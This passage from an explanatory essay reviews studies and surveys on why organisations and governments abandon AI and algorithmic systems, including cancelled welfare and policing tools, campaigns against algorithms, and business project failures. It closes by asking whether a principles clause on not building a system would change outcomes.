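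The survey's 28 eligible respondents, recruited through professional networks including LinkedIn and Slack, described 12 abandoned systems and 5 that they thought their organisations should have abandoned but didn't. Most of the abandoned projects ended well before deployment. Only one of the 12 stopped at the deployment stage, and four stopped while the team was still defining the problem.

| Factor | 91 public incidents | 17 survey cases |
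|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 (89%) | 3 (18%) |
| Stakeholder feedback | 45 (49%) | 8 (47%) |
| Legal concerns | 37 (41%) | 1 (6%) |
| Development problems | 23 (25%) | 14 (82%) |
| Organisational dynamics | 10 (11%) | 9 (53%) |
| Resource constraints | 4 (4%) | 9 (53%) |

These counts come from the paper's summary table. The paper's text gives slightly different counts for the incidents: 48 for stakeholder feedback, 38 for legal concerns, 26 for development problems and 3 for organisational dynamics. An appendix also lists different factors for one survey case, but none of these differences changes the pattern.

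The repository collects controversies, so a project that upset nobody is unlikely to be included, which partly explains the 89% figure. Journalists and campaigners rarely see a company's budget, which may be why only four incidents involve resources. Critics of Stanford's language model Alpaca had complained about misinformation, but when Stanford took it offline, the university's spokesperson mentioned the cost of maintaining it.

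The survey has other biases. Its respondents volunteered, were more inclined to describe projects that continued, and may not have wanted to describe their own employer's ethical failings, even anonymously. Even if Chappidi and Singh had drawn the cases at random, there are only 17, so the true share involving ethical concerns could be anywhere from about 6% to 41%. Still, respondents cited no ethical concerns about any of the five systems they thought should have been stopped. In one of these cases, the respondent had warned about hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first".

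Stakeholder feedback is about equally common in both sources, but it took different forms. In the incidents, it was often a public backlash or criticism from a civil rights group. In the survey, it included feedback from people the team had consulted, users' resistance to a pilot, and a team's expectation that academics would reject its method.

### Cancelled government systems

Drawing largely on public records, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found in *Automating Public Services* 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. Doubt about whether the system worked was the most common factor, in 31 cases. Criticism or protest from civil society was a factor in 26, critical press coverage in 24 and legal action in 19. Governments' own concerns about privacy, fairness or discrimination were a factor in 13.

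Half the systems ended after governments put them into use. Three ended during development and nine after a pilot. Bans or moratoria, many of them on facial recognition, blocked the other 18 in advance, though Redden and colleagues caution that some police forces may have tried the technology before the ban.

Twelve of the 61 systems dealt with welfare and benefits, as the city's fraud score does. Robodebt, Australia's system for recovering supposed overpayments, ran for nearly four years despite reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. If the city received 10,000 applications a year and took as long to abandon its score, the score would delay the rent of about 3,900 honest households in that time.

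Other governments stopped projects sooner. The German state of Baden-Württemberg asked outsiders to evaluate a predictive policing system it was testing, and their review informed its decision not to go ahead.

### How campaigns bring a system down

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 algorithms that critics wanted abandoned. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them. The researchers built a timeline of each case and identified six stages, which can overlap, repeat or be missing.

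| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | People learn that a system exists or does harm | A public report revealed that Pittsburgh had been trying out predictive policing for over a year |
| Diagnosis | Critics gather evidence | In Missouri, nurses filled in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate what a proposed home-care algorithm would do |
| Dissemination | Critics publicise it | The Associated Press reported on a child-welfare tool in Oregon |
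| Dialogue | The owner responds, or refuses to | An American eating disorder charity accused a user of its chatbot of lying, then retracted the accusation |
| Decision | The owner or an authority repairs, keeps or abandons the system | Twitter stopped using an algorithm to crop photographs |
| Death | The owner deals with the consequences, or doesn't | British exam boards replaced grades set by an algorithm with teachers' grades |

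Most of the 24 ended because an organisation that built or used the system chose to stop. Publicity could prompt that decision quickly. Oregon had been piloting its child-welfare tool for four years when it decided to drop it, two weeks after the Associated Press story. Courts could force an unwilling owner to stop, but this took years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to get a settlement.

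Consumer products were stopped faster than systems that organisations use on other people, who may not know that an algorithm is involved. The city's benefit applicants, for example, would see only that their money was late. A system that other work depends on is also harder to remove than a chatbot, because somebody has to build a process to replace it.

The researchers chose well-documented campaigns, so 24 out of 40 isn't a success rate for campaigns in general. They also suspect that owners had unpublished reasons for dropping their algorithms, such as pressure from shareholders or poor financial forecasts. A company that dropped an algorithm to save money might prefer to say it was responding to critics.

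### Who decides in public agencies

For *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (2024), Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Situate AI Guidebook, interviewed 16 people in three American public agencies about how they decide to create or adopt AI tools. The researchers approached 19 agencies, and the three that agreed may be unusually open about their work.

A single senior person could decide whether a tool was used. One agency had already paid for a finished tool that scored reports of possible child maltreatment by risk when a director objected to it. The director, who belonged to a minority and had been a teenage parent, doubted that the tool would have helped when child services became involved with the director's own family. The agency never deployed it. The manager who told the story believed that the tool would have rated the family as very low risk, and either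 of them could have been right.

Lawyers had advised some participants not to build a new decision tool at all, because its output might be used against the agency in a lawsuit. One agency leader avoided the lawyers, complaining that they "only consider the risks and not the benefits". Frontline workers had less influence than lawyers. They wanted a say in what a model should predict, but agencies mostly consulted them later, when piloting a tool.

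Sometimes nobody decides whether a city should use an AI system. Officials in a city government said suppliers use updates to add AI features to software the city already owns, without telling the city. Leon, Eslami and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 19 employees in seven American cities, found that decades-old purchasing practices help determine which AI a city buys and who has power over it. A city could adopt a good rule on when not to build AI and never apply it, because it buys its software under different rules.

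### Cost and failure in business

Companies drop many AI projects before launch. S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) reports a survey of 1,006 people in late 2024. The share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives before production rose from 17% to 42% in a year, and the average organisation scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept (small trials of whether an idea works).

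The most common challenges were doubts about accuracy and limited budgets, each named by 29%, followed by resistance from staff (28%) and customers (27%). Bias and fairness were named less often. These are obstacles to AI in general, not the recorded reasons for each cancellation. Scrapping a proof of concept is also often a good result, since the purpose of a trial is to find out cheaply whether an idea works.

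According to PPC Land (2026), KPMG surveyed 2,145 senior leaders and found that nearly half of their organisations had narrowed, delayed or paused AI agent deployments after operating costs began to exceed the value produced. But planned spending on AI barely changed, so many of these companies are probably moving money between AI projects.

### Why early refusals leave few records

When a manager rejects a proposal in a meeting, there is no product for anyone to use or be harmed by, and the manager may not write the decision down. Redden and colleagues found it hard enough to learn where governments were using automated systems, "let alone where the decisions not to pursue these systems are being made". Official registers may not help much. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) examines all 409 systems in the Canadian government's AI register, but the government presented the register as a list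 of AI in use across federal institutions, so it has no obvious place for rejected proposals.

Missing records can badly skew estimates of when AI projects stop. Suppose organisations reject 600 proposals and withdraw 100 systems after deployment. If 1% of the rejections and half of the withdrawals become public, a database will contain 6 rejections and 50 withdrawals. Withdrawals will make up 89% of the stopped projects in the database, but only 14% of all 700. As in this invented example, the repository's 85% could be accurate for public incidents but badly wrong for AI projects as a whole.

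Organisations also have little reason to publish refusals. A company may not want rivals to know what it tried, and an official may not want to explain a wasted budget. In 2011, Baumer and Silberman asked researchers to report the designs they had dropped, and Chappidi and Singh made much the same request 15 years later.

### Systems that come back

Chappidi and Singh excluded some incidents because the system later returned. Uber suspended its vehicles in Tempe, Arizona, but later continued operations in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped its Safe City video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis from its product and kept the rest.

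Systems often return because the decision to stop covered only one place, customer or feature. When a city cancels a contract, the supplier still has the software and can sell it elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues describe this happening with PredPol, a predictive policing company. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its product, the company renamed itself Geolitica. SoundThinking, another police supplier, acquired some of its intellectual property in 2023 and still maintains versions of the algorithms. Johnson and colleagues counted PredPol as abandoned because at least one customer had dropped it, so their 24 abandoned systems include some that remained in use elsewhere.

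The law can make it easy for a stopped project to return. The bans that Johnson and colleagues identified covered the use of a technology but not its development. After a court ruled against an algorithm that had cut home care in Arkansas, the state paid the whole settlement, with no contribution from the supplier.

A project can also return if the obstacle that stopped it was temporary. Survey respondents told Chappidi and Singh that their organisations might revive abandoned systems with "more time" or "better employee bandwidth". In three of the 12 abandoned projects, buying or outsourcing was cheaper or easier than building. Those organisations may have stopped development without giving up the idea, and an employee or customer might never notice that someone else had built the system.

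### What a clause could change

None of these studies recorded whether an organisation's AI principles included the option of not building a system, so they can't measure the effect of such a clause. The reasons they did record suggest that cost, failure, law and protest decide most cases, and that a sentence in a principles document would seldom change the outcome by itself. Protest can also shape the principles, as when Google wrote its list of excluded uses after its employees protested.

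A clause that set up a real go/no-go decision could still stop a project earlier. Most survey respondents reported no specific process for deciding whether to build or abandon a system. One team tried to identify fraudulent cryptocurrency users by grouping similar accounts. It lacked ground truth and found the data too hard to label, but abandoned the project only at the retraining stage. The city's old fraud files had the same problem, and someone could have raised it before training began. S&P Global's survey weakly supports deciding more carefully at the start. Among organisations with below-average failure rates, 54% considered the availability of data when choosing projects, compared with 42% of those with above-average rates.

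Stopping earlier also matters to the people affected, because owners seldom undo the harm later. Johnson and colleagues found that in most cases where owners abandoned an algorithm after deployment, they did not reconsider its past decisions. For example, the researchers found no sign that employers had looked again at job applications that an abandoned system had rejected.

A clause would matter most for a system that is cheap, accurate, legal and little known, because cost, poor test results, court rulings and protests would not stop it. The fraud score could be such a system if the city's software performed as promised and the city found a legal basis for it. Only someone with the authority to ask whether the city should delay 980 honest households' rent, and to act on the answer, would be likely to stop it.
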